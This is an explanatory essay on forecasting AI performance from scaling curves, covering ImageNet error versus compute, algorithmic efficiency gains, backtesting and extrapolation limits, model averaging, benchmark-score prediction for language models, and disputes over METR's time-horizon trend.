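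| | Target of 5% | Target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute with p = 15.5 | 10^4.0 times | 10^14.8 times |
| Saving if K falls tenfold | 10 times | 10 times |
| Saving if p falls by a third | about 20 times | about 85,000 times |
| Years to close the gap if K falls tenfold every three years | about 12 | about 44 |

The last row assumes that nobody increases the compute. If the exponential curve is right, lowering the constant helps much less. Each tenfold saving raises 1/E by only about 1.3, which lowers the error from 9% to about 8%, or from 2% to 1.95%. At one such saving every three years, getting from 9% to 1% would take about 200 years.

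Neither ImageNet study can show which kind of improvement took place, because both assume that better algorithms do not change the exponent. Thompson and colleagues let the year shift the line but not change its slope, and Erdil and Besiroglu let A and B change over time but keep α and β fixed.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe evidence that some improvements depend on scale. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a small network from 1989 that reads handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its error by more than half with no extra data or compute, which fits a lower constant. But a miniature vision transformer did poorly when limited to the same compute as the old network, although vision transformers work very well at large scale. This suggests that some newer designs help only with more compute, as we would expect if they lowered the exponent.

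Gundlach and colleagues tested this on language models. They first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time, including its optimizer and its method of tracking word order, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the savings, including the one from adopting the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined saving was a factor of 7.9, so the improvements partly overlap.

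They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. A transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements mainly lowered the constant. The LSTM had a worse exponent. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

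Extending these curves to about 10^22 operations, the compute of notable models in 2023, gives the total gain of 3,360. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and data, in line with the Chinchilla results, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20.

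The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer with more compute each year and invents nothing new. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an otherwise similar transformer.

Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that algorithmic improvement might itself require more computing power. If so, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. A forecast would then be too optimistic if it assumed that compute stops growing but algorithms still provide fixed yearly compute savings.

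The evidence for a changed exponent is still limited. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Other studies they cite found little change in exponents between designs, although one on speech also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs.

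All of this concerns language and speech. If vision is similar, most new ideas will reduce the compute needed to reach 1% error by a fixed factor, but design changes will rarely reduce how much compute must grow each time the error is halved.

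## How should a forecaster handle several curves that fit?

When several curves fit the data, a forecaster can look for conclusions that hold under all of them. Thompson and colleagues argue this way in the 2022 version of their study, writing that "even in the more-optimistic model", reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take 567 times more compute than the 9% already achieved. But they compare only the polynomial and exponential curves here, and the same paper contains a third curve with a much lower estimate.

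That curve is the linear-log fit, which the paper labels exponential. It predicts that error falls by 3.3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, so going from 9% to 5% takes about 16 times as much (11 to 30 times, allowing for uncertainty in the slope). The polynomial fit to the same 80 models gives about 1,200 times. The polynomial fits these models better and never predicts a negative error, which are good reasons to prefer it. But a forecaster who relies on those reasons can't also say that the conclusion holds whichever form is right.

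The factor of 567 also isn't tied to a date, although better algorithms keep lowering the compute required. In the regression that separates compute from the year of publication, going from 9% to 5% error takes about 9,000 times more compute with 2022 methods. If algorithms keep improving at the fitted rate, that factor falls to about 400 by 2026 and about 85 by 2028, so later training runs could need less than 567 times more compute. This is consistent with Thompson and colleagues, who count better algorithms among the ways to close the gap.

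A forecaster can still make a weaker claim that holds for all the curves. If they all pass through 24% and 9% error, as in the earlier comparisons, one more tenfold increase in compute lowers the error to between 5.7% and 7.9%, so none of them reaches 5% with that increase.

The claim that 1% error is out of reach depends more on the form of the curve. On the λ scale, where the linear-log form is 1, the polynomial 0 and the exponential −1, a curve with λ at about 0.7 reaches 1% error with roughly the compute of GPT-6 Astra, and curves with lower λ require more. So the conclusion that no existing training run would be enough holds for curves with λ below about 0.7, including the polynomial and the exponential, but not for curves closer to the linear-log. Reporting the λ at which a conclusion changes is more informative than listing curves that agree.

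It is also possible for all the curves to agree and be wrong, because they may share a false assumption. These curves are all smooth, for example, so none allows for a sudden change of slope.

### Fitting early models and predicting later ones

To backtest the curves, as suggested earlier, a researcher fits each one to the models that used less compute and predicts the error of the rest. A random split wouldn't work as well because most of the held-out models would lie between models in the fit, so the test would mainly measure interpolation.

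*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas with two, three and five constants to small models from the Pythia family. The average error on the fitted models fell from 4.7% to 2.7% to 2.1% as the number of constants rose, but the formula with three constants predicted the held-out models best. A forecaster who chose the formula with the best fit would have used five constants and predicted less accurately. The paper relates this to how strongly small errors in the data can shift the fitted constants, a problem that grows as a formula becomes more flexible.

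Suppose a researcher backtests the three curves on ImageNet by fitting them to models with errors from 24% down to 13%, then extending them to the compute at which the polynomial predicts 9%, about 50 times beyond the fitted range. The linear-log curve predicts 6.4% there and the exponential 10.2%. Published models typically differ from the fitted line by 12% to 15% of their error rate, so a few held-out models could be strong evidence against the linear-log form if the polynomial were right. The polynomial and exponential predictions differ by only about as much as a typical model differs from the fitted line, so separating them would take many more models, especially because the early fit would be uncertain.

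The result can also depend on where the researcher splits the data, so Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues repeated their tests with different compute cut-offs in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). A formula that predicts well from only one cut-off may have done so by chance.

Other researchers can backtest a fit only if its data and fitting details are published, and often they aren't. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling trends and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. Of these papers, 45 used a power law, but this doesn't show that all 45 teams tested the alternatives and rejected them.

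### How far beyond the data should a forecast go?

A sensible limit on extrapolation is the distance over which the method has already predicted well. Several studies of language models and related systems have tested how well such predictions hold, mostly for loss.

*Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models that analyse particle collisions. It fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, all below 10^19 FLOP. The law's predictions for five larger models, trained afterwards, were off by at most 0.66% of the loss. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues used a set of 104 language models to predict the loss of two larger training runs and their average error across a range of tasks. Predicting the task error required experiments closer in size to the target runs.

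*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compared rival formulas on seven large training runs that another team had held back from a set of about 400. Its formula did as well as one designed for that dataset and substantially better than the formula from the Chinchilla study.

| Study | What it predicted | Compute beyond the fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss | 300 times |
| *Predict before you train* | Loss | up to 113 times |
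| Gadre and colleagues | Average task error | 20 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times |
| *Practical Scaling Laws* | Loss | 1.7 to 5.4 times |

Krajewski and colleagues also cite a longer forecast by OpenAI, which predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from runs with about 1,000 times (three orders of magnitude) less compute. The polynomial curve puts 1% error on ImageNet about ten orders of magnitude of compute beyond the best model of 2022, and nobody has tested a forecast over a comparable range.

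The range tested in these studies doesn't justify extending the ImageNet polynomial to the 5% target, which it puts 567 times beyond the 9% model. The studies controlled how they trained their models, so their results scattered far less than those of published ImageNet models. The limit for ImageNet therefore has to come from ImageNet data. The backtest described above covers a factor of about 50, and extending the polynomial by that factor beyond the 9% model gives an error of about 6.3%. A forecaster can extend the curve further, but should present the result as an illustration of what the functional form implies.

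### Weighting several forms

A forecaster can use model averaging, which combines the curves' forecasts and weights each curve by its record. One simple rule starts with equal weights and multiplies each curve's weight by the likelihood it gave the held-out results. With two curves, a lead of 3 in log-likelihood makes the weights about 95% and 5%.

The results of Krajewski and colleagues show why using several forms can be better than choosing one. They compared a simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy with a broken power law, and each predicted the held-out models better on six of the 12 benchmarks. The choice could matter a lot on an individual benchmark. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the average error was 1.9 percentage points for the simple curve and 5.6 for the broken one. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it was 2.6 points for the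 simple curve and 0.4 for the broken one.

Averaging the curves' estimates works badly for the compute needed to reach a distant target. The polynomial and exponential fitted the 13 ImageNet models of 2020 equally well, so suppose each gets half the weight. For 1% error, the 2022 estimates are 10^33 and 10^92 operations. Their ordinary average is about half of 10^92, so the polynomial has almost no effect on it. Averaging the exponents gives about 10^62, which neither curve predicts. If any curve in the set has an error floor above 1%, its estimate is infinite and so is the average.

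A forecaster should report each curve's estimate separately, with its weight. "Half the weight is near 10^33 and half near 10^92" is awkward but describes the disagreement correctly. If one curve never reaches the target, its weight is the probability that no amount of compute will be enough.

The weights come from forecasts over short distances, so they don't show which form will do best ten orders of magnitude further on. Any form outside the set gets a weight of zero, so the set should include curves with floors and values of λ between the familiar ones.

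*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes earlier work for not estimating uncertainty. It trains a neural network on many artificial learning curves, including ones that get worse before they improve, instead of listing functional forms one by one. Given the start of a real curve, the network produces a range of possible continuations. The paper reports better uncertainty estimates than standard Bayesian fits of fixed formulas. The range still depends on which artificial curves the researchers generate, so they must still judge which shapes are plausible.

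*Practical Scaling Laws* uses conformal intervals, which set the width of a forecast's range from the size of its errors on data left out of the fit. These intervals are useful for new models similar to those used to measure the errors, but much less reliable for models far beyond that group.

### Forecasting error for a given amount of compute

Fixing the compute and predicting the error, as in the earlier ImageNet comparison, makes the forecasts much more stable. The table extends four curves through 24% and 9% error on ImageNet:

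| Compute, relative to the 9% model | Linear-log | Polynomial | Power law, 4% floor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| 100 times | 2.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 times | below zero | 4.7% | 6.0% | 6.4% |

Excluding the linear-log form, the three remaining curves predict an error between 5.9% and 7.1% at 100 times the starting compute. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach 5% error range from about 560 to more than 700,000 times the starting amount.

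The same curves give both the error at a given compute and the compute needed for a given error, but they are so flat that a small disagreement about error becomes a large one about compute. On the polynomial curve, compute grows as 1/E to the power 10.8, where E is the error. A 10% disagreement about error therefore becomes a factor of about 2.8 in compute, and a 50% disagreement becomes a factor of about 80. The effect is even stronger on the exponential curve.

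Ordinary statistical uncertainty is also much wider in compute than in error rate. At 1% error, the margin for the average polynomial line was ±1.7 orders of magnitude of compute. If compute is fixed at the line's estimate, the error rate ranges from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

The 2020 and 2022 versions of the study by Thompson and colleagues show how each kind of forecast changed with new data. The budget of 10^27 operations is close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

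| Forecast for ImageNet | Polynomial, 2020 | Polynomial, 2022 | Exponential, 2020 | Exponential, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for 1% error, FLOP | 10^37 | 10^33 | 10^129 | 10^92 |
| Error at 10^27 FLOP | about 6% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 6.7% |

The new data changed the compute estimates by 4 and 37 orders of magnitude. It changed the error forecasts by about two percentage points on both curves, and the gap between the polynomial and exponential forecasts stayed at nearly three points.

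Even when a forecast is stable, every curve could be wrong about the error at 10^27 operations, and the difference between 4.0% and 6.7% is still 1,350 mistakes on a test of 50,000 images. Someone who needs a particular error rate, such as a company with a safety requirement, needs a range of compute rather than a forecast at fixed compute, with "no finite amount" as a possible upper end. For most other purposes, a range of error at several realistic amounts of compute is more useful, and forecasters can check it against later models.

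### How researchers predict task scores now

Research on forecasting performance from compute has largely moved from image classifiers to language models. Researchers usually want to predict how a planned model will score on benchmarks before paying to train it.

In an early approach, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used records of past results to try to predict a model's score on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Their predictions in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* were based on the model's family, its number of parameters, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. This is useful for filling gaps in a table of existing results, but forecasting the performance of a much larger model is a different problem.

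Many later studies first predict a model's loss from its compute, then use a second curve to convert the loss into a task score. Loss usually falls smoothly, which makes the first step easier. The second curve is often S-shaped, because scores start near the level of guessing and can't exceed 100%. Gadre and colleagues used a related method, with a formula that links a model's loss to its average error across tasks.

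An average can hide tasks that don't follow the formula. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend for a single task could depend on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but improved steadily in another team's data. The two experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the data from Gadre and colleagues showed a trend, but the second team's data did not because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The ImageNet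 data also cover too narrow a range.

The direct approach skips the loss and fits the score to compute. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, used this formula:

−log Q = A/C^α

In the formula, Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the study first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. It included 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The formula was fitted to runs that used up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used to predict accuracy on the larger runs.

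| Method | Average miss on larger models, percentage points | R² on the fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two stages, linear second stage | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two stages, S-shaped second stage | 4.7 | 0.974 |

Krajewski and colleagues argue that in two-stage methods, errors from the first stage grow in the second. They also write that these methods often fit the original data better, but the averages in their table show the opposite. The broken power law is a clearer example of a good fit misleading a forecaster, because it had the highest R² but predicted worse than the simple curve.

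Their formula approaches the polynomial form, a power law in the error rate, as the error rate E gets small. It uses the negative natural logarithm of accuracy, 1 − E, which is then almost equal to E. At 9% error, for instance, its value is 0.094. Fitted to the 24% and 9% error rates on ImageNet, the formula reaches 1% error after 9.6 more orders of magnitude of compute, compared with 10.3 for the polynomial.

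This gives the polynomial some support on scores as well as on loss, but only over a short distance. Krajewski and colleagues didn't test the ImageNet exponential, and their main formula assumes that perfect accuracy is possible. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a compute threshold that differed between tasks. When they trained models only on general web text, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance, so their curves apply to a particular mix of training data.

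*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says that attempts to predict task scores have had mixed results, partly because the difficulties of predicting loss carry over and add up. It also cites a finding that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities when trained on the same data, even if their designs differ. A two-stage forecast is therefore more reliable when the developer keeps the data fixed, a condition that published models from different teams rarely meet.

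*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves can describe every task. Instead of fitting a fixed formula, it trains a neural network on the past scores and losses of openly available models to predict their later scores. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss. It also worked on model types and tasks absent from its training data. This is good evidence for letting past curves guide a forecast, but the network has no examples of models far larger than any yet built.

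Training after pre-training adds another difficulty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that methods such as teaching a model to follow instructions can change its scores substantially without changing its pre-training compute. The paper therefore estimates the best score attainable at each level of compute instead of the average. Thompson and colleagues had a similar aim when they fitted a separate line to the most efficient ImageNet models.

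### The same problem in forecasts over time

A recent dispute about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, involves the same choice between curves, with time in place of compute. METR measures a model's time horizon, or how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its original study found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

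Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in units of time, which gives the newest models with the longest horizons the most influence, while METR had fitted the logarithm of time. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the fits aren't directly comparable and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is. Their more detailed model gave forecasts similar to METR's for dates up to about July 2026.

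Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four curve shapes fitted about equally well. As with ImageNet, the forecasts differed more the further the curves were extrapolated. The exponential put month-long tasks in September 2028, ten months later than a curve with accelerating growth. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the gap between those two curves was 31 months, and the S-shaped curve almost never reached that length. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the exponential or slightly faster growth, but adding those data barely changed how well the four shapes fitted.

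New results so far are evidence against an early slowdown. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the next model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis as evidence that growth had not levelled off. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that required judgement.

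The measurements are also becoming less certain. METR (2026) warned in March that its results depended more on the choice of analysis as models came close to solving all its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Such an error changes the beginning of the curve less than the end, where a forecaster looks for signs of a slowdown.
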